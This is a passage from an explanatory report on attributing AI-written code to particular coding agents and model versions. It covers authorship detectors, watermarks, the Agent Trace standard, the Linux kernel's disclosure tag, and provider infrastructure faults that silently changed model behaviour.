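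On a smaller sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a much more capable model, scored 0.802 after seeing 16 labelled examples, about the same as the word-based detector's 0.799.

### Why most of the flagged commits are human

The AUC does not depend on how common agent commits are, but the usefulness of a flag does. In the main test, agents had made 5.9% of the commits. At the cut-off score the researchers chose, the best detector caught 49.7% of the agent commits (its recall), and 33.2% of the commits it flagged were by agents (its precision). For 1,000 commits, that works out roughly as follows:

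| | By agents | By humans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All commits | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |
| Flagged commits | 29 | 59 | 88 |

The detector flags about half of the agent commits and wrongly flags only about 6% of the human ones. But because there are 16 times as many human commits, most of the commits it flags are human. If agents had made 500 of the 1,000 commits, the same detector would flag about 249 agent commits and 31 human ones, for a precision of 89%. Testing a detector on equal numbers of human and agent commits can therefore make it look far more reliable than it would be in use.

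A stricter cut-off is not enough to fix this. Another detector used 32 measurements of each commit, such as the length of its message. Agents wrote 31.6% of the 1% of commits it scored highest, and these were only 5.3% of all agent commits.

The true precision may be somewhat higher, because some of the supposedly human commits could be unsigned agent work. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined 6,618 pull requests that a research dataset labels as human and found explicit traces of AI tools in 5% of them. Ghaleb also ran a detector that had no access to those traces. Of the pull requests it rated more than 90% likely to be AI-written, 39% contained traces. Some apparent false alarms are therefore correct, but nobody knows how many.

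### Long messages and large changes

Most of the evidence comes from how agents describe their work. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code commit message has 73 words, compared with 10 for humans. Horikawa and colleagues' word-based detector did just as well with the message alone as with the message and code together, but its AUC fell to 0.716 with the code alone.

Much of the remaining accuracy comes from the size of the change. A detector that used only three numbers (words in the message, lines changed and files changed) scored 0.789, almost the same as the 0.792 of the detector with 32 measurements. When Claude Code commits were compared with human commits of similar size from the same repository, programming language and month, the word-based detector's AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.600. Its AUC from the code alone was 0.533, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

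This is a problem for an investigator, who usually wants to know who wrote certain lines. A programmer who copies an agent's code and types a five-word commit message unintentionally removes most of the evidence. A programmer who writes the code by hand but asks an agent to write the commit message makes the code look AI-written.

Detection also works poorly for agents that were missing from the training data. When the researchers withheld all Claude Code commits from training, the word-based detector's AUC for them was 0.524. The detector with 32 measurements had an AUC of 0.702, but at the cut-off chosen for the other agents it identified only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Results were better for Cursor, Devin and Jules, but they were based on far fewer commits. This weakness matters because investigators need detectors for agents that don't label their commits, which are harder to train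 on than agents that do.

Detector performance also changes over time. A detector trained on commits from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot the next month, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 that August. Copilot's message templates became less common and then returned, which may explain the dip. For Claude Code, the word-based detector's AUC fell from 0.733 in July 2025 to 0.631 in August 2026, but retraining on newer commits raised the August figure to 0.801. An investigator could partly avoid this problem by training on signed commits from the same period as the suspect commit.

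Horikawa and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide which commits to review first. For traceability, they want coding agents to record authorship at the time of the commit.

### Choosing among five known agents

An earlier result looks much stronger. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a program to identify which AI agent wrote a pull request and reported an F1 score (precision and recall combined) of 97.2% across 33,580 pull requests.

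The task was easier in several ways. Every pull request came from Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor or Claude Code, so the program did not have to distinguish AI-written pull requests from human ones or handle an unfamiliar agent. Codex had submitted 64.9% of them, so always answering "Codex" would have been right that often. The overall score gives the most weight to the most common agents. The program's recall was 57% for Claude Code, which had only 458 pull requests.

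The program could also use the pull request's description and all its commit messages, where agents have conspicuous habits. Copilot, for example, opens 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan".

Some of the agents' apparent habits came from signatures in their commit messages. Ghaleb's first study found that the most useful clue was the share of commit messages with more than one line. But the study did not report removing signatures, and a co-author line turns a one-line message into a multi-line one. When Ghaleb removed such text in the follow-up, *AgenTag*, the share of multi-line messages fell from 84% to 28% for Devin and from 55% to 2% for Copilot.

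Most agents remained easy to identify without their signatures. When Ghaleb removed every marker in the follow-up, the F1 score for identifying Codex from descriptions and commit messages fell by less than one percentage point. Claude Code's score fell from 72% to 45%, so identifying it had depended heavily on its signature. In a separate test with more balanced numbers of each agent, the changed code alone gave an overall score of 59%, compared with 89% for the descriptions and messages. This agrees with Horikawa and colleagues' finding that the code is the weakest evidence.

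If an investigator already knows that one of a few agents made a change, these methods could help determine which one. They would identify the agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, but not the model version it was using.

### How little the search methods overlap

Traces outside the suspect commit can also help. In their census of 180 million repositories, Khosravani and Mockus searched for four kinds of trace and checked samples of the matches by hand. The figures below cover December 2025 to April 2026.

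| Trace | Example of a tool that leaves it | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| An account belonging to the agent | OpenHands | 100% |
| A signature in the commit message | Replit | 90.5% |
| The tool's name added to the author's name | Aider | 86.8% |
| A configuration file in the project | Copilot | 92.0% |

The matches are mostly right, but each method misses many commits. Searching for Claude Code's own account found 28,154 commits up to late 2025. Adding a search for signatures in commit messages brought the total to 850,157, so the account search alone found 3.3% of the known commits. Only 21,971 commits turned up in both searches.

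Other tools leave traces in different places. In data up to December 2024, Copilot's configuration file appeared in 92,276 projects, but fewer than 0.5% of commits showed any trace of Copilot. Aider's configuration files appeared in only four projects, but 25,215 commits were by people with "(aider)" after their names. Pull requests contain more AI-written code, including most of Codex's known work.

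When a commit has no signature, the configuration file is probably the most useful of these traces for a single investigation. It suggests which tool the team used and may contain the model's standing instructions. But it doesn't show which lines the tool wrote, and a team may have added the file without using the tool much. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude configuration files in 21,078 projects, about 7,700 of which had no commit with a recognised Claude signature.

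### Can style separate two versions of a model?

Under laboratory conditions, a classifier can identify which AI model wrote a piece of code. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) gave 4,000 programming tasks to eight models and collected 32,000 C programs. Their classifier distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o, two OpenAI models released about a year apart, with 97.56% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It was right 95.4% of the time when choosing among five models from different companies.

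Comments, the notes programmers write to explain code, were a strong clue to which model wrote it. In one pair of examples, both models wrote the same short program, but only GPT-4o explained what each step did. Removing comments lowered one standard classifier's accuracy in the five-model test from 92.65% to 85.45%, but the code still had a recognisable style without them.

This seems to conflict with the finding that code is weak evidence of which agent made a change. The results probably differ because Bisztray and colleagues used complete programs, each written from scratch by one model and not edited by people. Their tasks also came from 300 templates, so the classifier's training data usually included other solutions to nearly the same task. By contrast, a commit to an existing project may change three lines that have to match the code around them.

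The classifier also had to choose from a fixed list of models, and the researchers did not test it on deliberately disguised code. It needed about 2,000 programs from each model to approach its full accuracy, and an investigator could not generate these from a version that its developer had withdrawn. Two releases of the same model from different dates might also be harder to tell apart than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

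*Code Fingerprints* (2026) reports reliable attribution among four models in four programming languages, using a method that separates the features of the task from the style of the model. However, in *AICD Bench* (2026), Orel, Azizov and colleagues assembled code from 77 models and argue that identifying individual models is becoming impractical as their number grows. They propose identifying the model's family instead, such as Llama or Gemini. Across their tests, which also included distinguishing human from AI code, they judged current detectors "far below practical usability", particularly for unfamiliar kinds of code and for code that both people and models had worked on.

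Knowing only the model family is often not enough to trace a failure. If an investigator already knows that a file came from one of two versions, comparing styles might show which is more likely. Searching the world's code for everything one version wrote is much harder, because most of the matches would probably be false, just as most of the flagged commits were written by humans.

### Watermarks in code

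A model developer could deliberately make a model's style distinctive with a statistical watermark, a hidden pattern in the output that someone with the right key can detect.

One type works while the model is writing. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each from many possibilities. The watermarking program uses the previous token to divide the possibilities into a "green" and a "red" list, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. A detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If half of all tokens would be green by chance, the strength of the evidence in a text of *n* tokens is:

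z = (green tokens − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)

Suppose 60% of the tokens are green. In a file of 400 tokens, that is 240 green tokens, compared with 200 expected by chance. This gives a z of 4, and ordinary code would reach that count less than once in 20,000 tries. In a fix of 40 tokens, it is 24 compared with 20, so z is only about 1.3, and ordinary code would reach that count more than one time in ten.

Watermarks that influence a model's choice of tokens are harder to use in code because its grammar often leaves only one sensible next token. Forcing a different one could break the program, so some schemes leave those places unmarked and have fewer tokens to count during detection. Most of these watermarks also show only whether code is marked, without identifying the model version that wrote it.

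Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, propose a scheme for identifying the model that wrote a piece of code. Their program edits finished code without changing what it does. It may rename the variable "num_val" as "NumVal", or write "a < b" as "b > a". Each choice stores one or two binary digits of a four-character label for the model, and the program repeats the digits across the file so that a few edits don't destroy them. They suggest using the scheme in incident response, where a software team would identify the model release behind a vulnerability, notify the model's developer and check other affected code.

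In tests on 1,750 Python files, the scheme recovered the label from every unedited file, and from 97.6% after the researchers renamed eight variables. But the label and its error correction take up at least 32 bits, and Choi and colleagues' short example function has only about four places to store them. A small commit would often have too few places as well. Rewriting the code with another model removes the watermark, and a reviewer might change some of the odd names to keep the style consistent.

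Choi and colleagues write that no deployed watermark is yet adequate for attributing code to a model. Their own watermark would also depend on the model's developer to add it and to keep secret the key needed to read it. After a costly failure, an investigator would therefore need help from the company whose model was under suspicion.

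## Agent Trace and the records an investigator needs

A coding agent's harness sends each request to a particular model, so it can record that model's name at the time of an edit. An investigator with this record doesn't have to guess the model from the code's style or ask the model developer to read a watermark. *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard from the company that makes the Cursor coding agent, gives these records a common format. With a complete record, an investigator can trace a faulty line to a model and a conversation within minutes. However, a valid record can omit both, and even a complete one lacks much of the information needed to work out why the model made the mistake.

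### What a trace record contains

Agent Trace describes what a trace record should look like and leaves it to others to write the software that creates one. The shared format is meant to let any compliant tool read any other tool's records, which would help teams whose programmers use several coding agents.

Every record has a format version, a unique ID, a time and a list of files. Each file entry lists the conversations that contributed to the file and the range of lines that came from each. Optional fields give the revision (in Git, the commit), the tool and its version, a link to the conversation, and the contributor type, which can be "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". An AI contributor can also have a model identifier, such as "anthropic/claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which ends in the model version's date.

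Agent Trace's record of which model wrote which lines is more precise than a co-author line, which covers a whole commit. In the draft's main example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote lines 42 to 67 of one file and GPT-4o wrote lines 10 to 25 of another in the same conversation.

The draft explicitly excludes judgements about the quality of the code and about who legally owns it. It covers authorship attribution only.

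### A lookup from start to finish

Suppose the code in that example goes into an app, and months later the app crashes. The error log points to line 71 of parser.ts, the first of the two files. The investigator then takes four steps:

1. Run git blame on line 71. It returns the commit that last changed the line, a1b2c3d4. With an option that shows original line numbers, it also reveals that this was line 55 at the time, because someone has since added 16 lines above it.
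2. Find the trace record for commit a1b2c3d4, and the entry for parser.ts within it.
3. Find the range that contains line 55, which is lines 42 to 67.
4. Read the details for that range. The contributor is Claude Opus 4.5, the tool is version 2.4.0 of Cursor, and a link leads to the conversation.

The original line number is easy to overlook. The draft's instructions use "line N" for both the line to look up in Git and the line to find in the record, although they also state that a record's line numbers refer to the original commit. An investigator who searched this record for line 71 would find nothing and might conclude that a person wrote the line.

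The lookup depends on git blame finding the right commit. If it returns a commit that only changed the line's spacing, the trace record describes the wrong edit. An optional content hash, a short code computed from the text of the range, can help when somebody moves the code to another file, because the same text always gives the same hash. But changing a single character gives a different hash, so the hash can't be used to find code that has been edited. The draft's example also uses MurmurHash, which was built for speed rather than security, so a matching hash is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the code.

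### What a valid record can leave out

The draft includes a minimal valid record, which contains little more than a time, a file name, a range of lines from 1 to 50 and the word "ai". It has no commit, tool, model or conversation. An investigator with this record could not complete the second step of the lookup, and would learn only that some AI wrote fifty lines of some version of the file. The formal rules for checking records do not even require a contributor. They also mistakenly require a two-part version number such as "1.0", so a strict checker would reject the draft's own examples, which are labelled "0.1.0".

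Optional fields make Agent Trace easier to adopt, because a tool that cannot identify the model it used can still record the lines of code. But this means a tool can support Agent Trace without recording the model, so a software team that wants to trace failures should ask which fields the tool fills in.

A model identifier can also be too vague. The other model in the draft's example is identified only as "openai/gpt-4o", a name OpenAI has used for several dated releases. Even a dated name may not be enough, because a model developer can change how it runs a model without renaming it.

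Rebases and squash merges are a bigger problem because both produce commits with new identifiers, so git blame returns an identifier that no trace record contains. A rebase reapplies commits on top of a newer copy of the project. Squash merges hid most of Codex's commits from Khosravani and Mockus. Cursor writes only that it expects different tools to try different solutions, which may influence later versions of Agent Trace. Jujutsu, a less common alternative to Git, has change identifiers that stay the same after a rebase.

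The draft also leaves open where to store the records. A record can't be part of the commit it identifies, because Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents, and adding the record would change the identifier. Tools therefore have to keep the records elsewhere, and an ordinary copy of the project may not include them.

### The first tools

In April 2026 the technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) rated Agent Trace "Assess", its label for something worth exploring. It saw "early signals of adoption", including support from the coding agents Cline and OpenCode and from Git AI, a program for tracking AI-written code. In November the draft was still version 0.1.0 and a request for comments, as it had been in January.

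Agentdiff, a tool that uses the format, shows how the format's gaps might be filled. It works with Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, Copilot and several other agents. Each time an agent edits a file, a small program records the agent, the model, the edited lines and the first 100 or so characters of the request. When the programmer commits, agentdiff matches these details to the changes and writes a trace record. It later uploads the record to a separate area of the repository and sets up teammates' Git to download that area too.

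According to Agent Trace's documentation, records are never lost in a rebase or squash merge because each has its own ID. But an investigator who starts from the resulting commit still has to match it to the old record, perhaps by comparing files and lines.

The tool works only if each programmer installs it and someone enables it in each repository. It cannot detect when a programmer pastes in code from a chatbot's website, and would presumably count that code as human-written. The model name in a record may also be of no use to an investigator. One entry in agentdiff's sample output gives the model as "cursor-fast", which does not identify the underlying model or its date.

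Another tool, agent-trace CLI, keeps its records on the programmer's computer and can share them as Git notes, which are comments attached to commits. All these projects are young, and their existence doesn't show how many software teams keep usable records.

### The log that causal attribution needs

In the invented case of the clinic's invoice page, a perfect Agent Trace record would name the model that wrote the page. It would not contain the cause of the failure, the outdated sentence about the gateway. An investigator might find that sentence through the record's link to the conversation, if the link still worked and the conversation included the standing instructions.

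The investigator would need a fuller log to rerun the task and test possible causes. Parts of that log belong to the tool vendor, the company that supplies the coding agent. With Claude Code, the tool vendor and the model developer are the same company, but with Cursor they can be different.

| Field | Why an investigator needs it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated model version | To rerun the task and find the version's other work | Model developer; the tool vendor knows which name it requested |
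| Harness version and standing instructions | An update or an outdated instruction can change the code | Tool vendor for built-in instructions; software team for its own |
| Sampling settings | They affect how often the model makes unlikely choices | Tool vendor and model developer |
| Files and tool results the agent read | The model may have copied the error from them | Software team, and sometimes the tool vendor |
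| Permissions | They show what the agent could do without asking | Software team |
| Human edits and approvals | They separate people's work from the model's | Software team |
| Tests run, with results | They show whether a test was missing or someone ignored a failure | Software team |
| Release identifier | It links the commit to the program that failed and to everyone who runs it | Software team |

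Sampling settings may look like a minor detail, but they can change the result of a rerun a great deal. The main one is temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely token. Suppose that at one point in the code the model gives the right token a probability of 90% and a faulty one 10%, and that these are the only two options. At a temperature of *T*, the chance of the fault is:

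0.1^(1/*T*) ÷ (0.1^(1/*T*) + 0.9^(1/*T*))

The chance of the fault is 10% at a temperature of 1, about 1.2% at 0.5, and 25% at 2. If the original setting was 1 and an investigator reran the task a hundred times at 0.5, they would probably see the fault once or not at all and might wrongly clear the model.

The records an investigator needs are split among several parties. When a Cursor user picks a Claude model, the software team has the code, tests and releases, Cursor has its harness, and only Anthropic can say exactly which weights and serving software produced the answer. The three sets of records are much easier to join if each includes the same request ID. Agent Trace has no dedicated field for this ID, but a tool could put it in the section for extra data.

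Some newer tools store more of the context. Trace (2026) saves full transcripts of requests and responses beside the commits, along with the files the agent touched. agentdiff can record which files an agent read and what it was trying to do, but it relies on the agent to submit this information. The agent may leave out a file, so this record is weaker evidence than a log the harness makes automatically. Git AI lets programmers question an agent about old code, using the original transcript. The answers may help an investigator find the relevant passage, but the transcript is better evidence because the model writes the answers afterwards and they could be wrong.

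### How long the records last and whether to trust them

Claude Code keeps local transcripts for 30 days by default, and the AI companies' own copies may not last any longer. OpenAI and Anthropic offer some business customers zero-retention contracts, which bar the companies, with limited exceptions, from storing requests or answers after responding. Customers want these contracts to protect their code and their clients' data. If someone discovers a vulnerability eight months later, the transcript linked in the trace record may no longer exist unless the software team saved its own copy.

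Saving copies of transcripts creates a privacy problem, because they can contain passwords, customers' details and unreleased plans. agentdiff includes the opening of each prompt in its records by default. Once a programmer uploads the records, anyone with access to the repository can read those excerpts, which means everyone if the project is public. A team can switch the excerpts off, but it then loses the only part of the request that the tool normally captures.

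As a compromise, the team can put a hash of the transcript in the permanent record and keep the transcript private. If the team later hands over the transcript, an investigator can compute the hash again and check that nobody has altered the text. This requires a secure hash such as SHA-256, and it can't recover a deleted transcript. Hashing also protects short secrets poorly. For example, an outsider could find a six-digit code by hashing all million possibilities and checking which one matches. Adding a long, secret random number before hashing prevents this.

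Trust matters because the software team holds most of the log and may also be at fault. agentdiff can seal each record with a digital signature, a cryptographic code that only the holder of a private key can produce. (These signatures are different from the ones that name an AI tool in a commit.) If anyone edits a sealed record, the signature check fails. But the key is on the programmer's computer, so a dishonest programmer could change a record before sealing it. The seal shows whose key was used and that the record has not changed since, but not that the record was true.

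Sealing each record separately also doesn't reveal whether someone has deleted one. A hash chain does, because each entry's hash depends on the one before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(contents of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If a team removes or rewrites entry 200 of 500, every later hash changes. The team could recompute those hashes, so someone outside it, such as a customer or an auditor, needs to keep a copy of the latest one. If the team then rewrites its history, the new hashes won't match that copy.

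### Should software teams log everything?

There is a good case against keeping transcripts. Most commits never cause a serious failure, so most of the log would go unread, but every transcript adds to what a thief could steal. A team may also have to produce its detailed records in court, and would have less to hand over if it had kept none. Programmers may dislike having their questions and mistakes on file, and some might switch to a tool that keeps no log.

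These objections apply mostly to keeping transcripts, and much of the log is neither large nor private. A permanent record could include the model version, harness version, settings, test results, release identifier and hashes. At 2 kilobytes per commit, a team making 10,000 commits a year would add only 20 megabytes. The log also doesn't need copies of most files the agent read, because Git already has them. The starting commit, a list of file names and any uncommitted changes by the programmer are enough.

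The team could then keep the transcripts, encrypted, for a limited time, and keep them longer after an incident or for sensitive code such as logins and payments. This would work well for failures that appear quickly. Moonwell's false price caused losses as soon as it took effect, so a transcript with a 30-day limit might well have survived. If people find a vulnerability years later, after the transcript has been deleted, an investigator would still know which model version wrote the code and could look for other code from that version, but probably couldn't reconstruct the request. For most software, that is a reasonable trade-off for not storing years of private conversations.

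### The Copilot co-author line in Visual Studio Code

Most programmers never change their tools' settings, so which records exist depends largely on the default. For example, in spring 2026 Microsoft changed whether Visual Studio Code credited Copilot in commits by default. *VS Code changes default for Copilot co-author attribution in commit messages*, by dmitrivMS, describes three values for the setting: no credit, credit to Copilot for code from its chat and agent features, and credit to Copilot for any AI-generated code.

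VS Code's setting for crediting Copilot was off by default when it arrived in March. The It's FOSS article *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* reports that a Microsoft product manager proposed switching the default to the broadest option, and that a colleague merged the change on 16 April without telling users. The change reached users on 22 April. After that, Copilot could receive the same credit for a single accepted suggestion as for an entire file.

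Programmers found false credits in commits they had written without Copilot, even with the editor's AI features disabled. The editor added the line after they had finished the commit message, so they could not see it in time to remove it. Microsoft apologised, fixed the faulty detection and turned the setting off again in May.

How much an investigator can infer from a Copilot credit therefore depends on the date of the commit. From late April until the programmer installed the fix, the credit is weak evidence that Copilot wrote anything. Outside that period, the credit was off by default, so its absence is very little evidence that Copilot wasn't used. The number of Copilot credits would also have jumped over those months for reasons unrelated to how much people used it.

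### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

The Linux kernel project tried to get this information from contributors rather than from their tools. In July 2025, Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs*, proposed a tag naming the tool and its version, and asked contributors to include the prompt where possible. The "Assisted-by" tag that the project adopted includes the model version but not the prompt.

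Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for wanting the model version. If a court ruled against a model over copyright, or a model turned out to be prone to a particular kind of security flaw, the project could find the commits that model might have affected. Both are forward searches, from a model to its commits. Corbet would not guess whether either would ever prove useful.

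Few contributors complied. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 cycle carried the tag, about 10%. One maintainer guessed that around 90% of contributors were using language models. If AI had helped with even half of the changes, only about one in five of those would have carried the tag.

Some contributors had not read the rule, and others feared hostility towards people who use AI. A networking maintainer complained that the contributors whose code most needs a label, inexperienced people who simply trust a model's output, were the least likely to add one. This maintainer was also deleting the tags automatically because they regarded them as advertising. Another participant pointed out that the rule did not define how much help from a model required a tag.

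On 8 October 2026, the kernel's senior maintainers agreed to drop the requirement. Sasha Levin, who had argued a year earlier for recording the version number, posted the change the next day. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who in July had wanted to keep the tag as a signal to reviewers, now supported removing it. The change had not been merged by 16 October, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the change, arguing that contributors must understand their code whatever tools they use.

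Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but they suggested putting that information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of changes. Reviewers will see it there, but Git normally won't store it with the code, so an investigator would have to search old emails. According to a message in the kernel discussion, the cloud-software project Kubernetes similarly requires contributors to disclose AI use but forbids them to credit AI tools in commits.

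LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post hostile to the decision, objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code caused a serious defect. That was already true of most of the kernel's AI-assisted code, because so little of it was tagged. Still, the 1,884 tagged changes gave investigators a partial list to search if they suspected a model version. Guessing the author later may also become harder. Commit messages are the best evidence that detectors have, and Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that kernel maintainers have funding to use language models to write and edit those messages, as well as to review patches.

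The kernel's experience is a strong argument for automatic records. A rule that depends on each contributor's memory and honesty misses most of the information, especially from careless contributors.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some logging, but only for high-risk AI systems. These systems must automatically record events while they operate, so that people can spot risks and monitor performance. Companies that supply the systems and organisations that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

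These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

Ordinary coding tools are not on the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets credit, and controlling safety in transport or robot-assisted surgery. A coding agent does not become high-risk just because a team uses it to write software for one of these purposes. If a team uses Claude Code to build an AI system that ranks job applicants, the Act requires logs of the ranking system in operation, but not of the session in which Claude wrote the system's code.

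## Anthropic's 2025 faults: one model name, changing behaviour

In August and September 2025, three server faults at Anthropic made several Claude models give worse answers, including broken code. The models' names and weights stayed the same. If an investigator's trace record from those weeks showed only the model's name, they would probably have blamed the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have since disclosed similar changes. Outsiders can detect some of them, but few tests can show how a service was running when it produced a particular line of code.

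### The three faults

Anthropic published a postmortem on 17 September, after weeks of user complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the faults, which overlapped in time.

One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the fault from 5 August to 4 September and says it grew worse from 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

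In another fault, Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips, causing errors in token generation. Some answers contained odd characters or broken code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.

The remaining fault was in how servers chose the next token. Before picking a token, a server can narrow the options to the few most likely, and Anthropic used a fast, approximate method for this. An error in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, made the method go wrong. The fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's notice also lists Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 as affected by what seems to be the same fault.

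Suppose that at one point in a program the model gives the right token a probability of 90%, a faulty token 6% and a third token 4%. If the narrowing step drops the right token, the other two probabilities are scaled up to total 100%, and the faulty token's chance rises from 6% to 60% even though the model's weights are unchanged.

Anthropic took about a month to open an incident after the routing fault began. Each fault caused different symptoms on different hardware at different rates, so users' complaints did not suggest a single cause. The company's tests missed the problems, and detailed reports from users helped it find them. By then, some users suspected that Anthropic had quietly swapped the models or lowered their quality to save computing power. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand.

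### How the name would have misled an investigator

Suppose Sonnet 4 normally omits a certain security check in 2% of answers, and the wrong servers raise that to 20%. In the worst hour, the overall rate would be 0.84 × 2% + 0.16 × 20%, or about 4.9%. A software team that knew only the model's name would conclude that Sonnet 4 had begun omitting the check more than twice as often, and might switch to another model. If the team reran the task in October, after the repair, the rate would be 2% again, and the team might attribute the original error to chance. Both conclusions would be wrong for the answers that came from the wrong servers.

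Searching forward by model name would work badly too. A search for Sonnet 4 would return everything that model wrote in those weeks, most of it from servers with no fault, and would miss the code that Opus 4 and 4.1 wrote on the misconfigured TPU servers.

At the time, Anthropic told customers that models with the same date in their names "are identical across all platforms and do not change". That was true of the weights, but customers could easily have taken it as a promise about the answers. Anthropic's current guidance, *Model IDs and versioning*, guarantees that the weights behind a name are fixed but warns that the request router, safety classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) and sampling logic can change. If a stable model starts behaving differently, it gives an infrastructure update as the most likely cause.

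### Aliases and automatic routing

Some names don't even identify one set of weights. An alias is a name that points to whichever version is newest, and Anthropic's *Models overview* explained in 2025 that the company typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its version names with the 4.6 models, so "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is one fixed version. Moonwell's co-author line, which named Claude Opus 4.6, was therefore specific enough to identify the weights.

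OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records updates to the alias "chat-latest" on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. An investigator who finds that name in a log has to use the date to work out which model it referred to.

A service may also route a request to a model other than the one the user chose. In *Ask HN* (2026), a user of OpenAI's Codex posted a log from 12 February in which the response carried the name "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", although the user had selected GPT-5.3-Codex. This is one person's unconfirmed report, but as a simple precaution, developers can record the model name in the response as well as the one in the request.

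### Changes to the servers and the harness

OpenAI's models have also changed behaviour without changing names. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their tests. Given the same screenshot and request, a coding agent might have built a better page after the fix than before it.

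A company can also lower a model's numerical precision, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory and money. This is called quantization. It slightly changes the model's calculations, so the model sometimes outputs different tokens. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because many companies may offer the same model at different precisions.

In spring 2026, the trouble was in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products:

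- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so the model kept losing track of why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
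- On 16 April, it added a standing instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. One test later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The lower effort setting would affect any rerun that relied on the defaults. Moonwell's faulty update took effect on 15 February, when the default effort was high. If the contributor used Claude Code with that default, an investigator who repeated the task in mid-March would have given the same model less time to think. The investigator might then have blamed the model for errors it had not made in February.

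The reasoning bug is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on transcripts, because a saved transcript could still contain reasoning that the harness had stopped sending to the model. An investigator would then wrongly assume that the model's input still included its reasoning for an earlier function.

Detection was slow again. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but its staff and tests did not initially reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments helped to hide the reasoning bug, which took over a week to confirm. A complete trace record could have helped this time, because the harness version was one of the things that changed. Anthropic ties the reasoning fix to version 2.1.101 of Claude Code, so a team that had recorded the version could have narrowed down which sessions to check. In the 2025 faults, the change was on Anthropic's servers, so the team's own records could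 not have captured it.

### Configuration fingerprints

A provider can reveal that its servers changed without saying what changed. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes a field called "system_fingerprint" returned with an answer. OpenAI defines it as an identifier for the combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration that produced the answer. If two answers have different fingerprints, something other than chance may explain why the answers differ.

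The fingerprint does not show what changed, and it changes when the customer changes the request's settings. A team can use it only if they saved it at the time. OpenAI designed it to be used with a seed, a number that makes the model's random choices mostly repeatable, but now marks the seed as deprecated. According to a user's post in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, OpenAI's newer Responses interface does not accept a seed. GPT-6 Astra requires that interface for tool use, so coding agents are among the programs with the least control over repeatability.

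### Detecting a change from outside

Without a fingerprint, outsiders can test a service repeatedly and look for a shift. The method in Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, is to send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in return, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These are the logarithms of the chances the model gave each token. They vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages over two periods:

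size of change = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

A result of 1 means a typical token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change only when the result was above 1 and far outside the service's usual variation.

They tested 189 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) every hour for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. They found none at the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were to open-weight models. No provider confirmed a change, so some could be false alarms, although the strict threshold makes it unlikely that many are. The tests could also have missed smaller changes.

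The test costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, so a software team could afford to run it on every model it uses. But only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. GPT-6 Astra does not return them either. The test could also miss a fault like the one in Haiku 3.5, which affected the choice of token after the model had calculated the probabilities.

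### Is it the model the seller claims?

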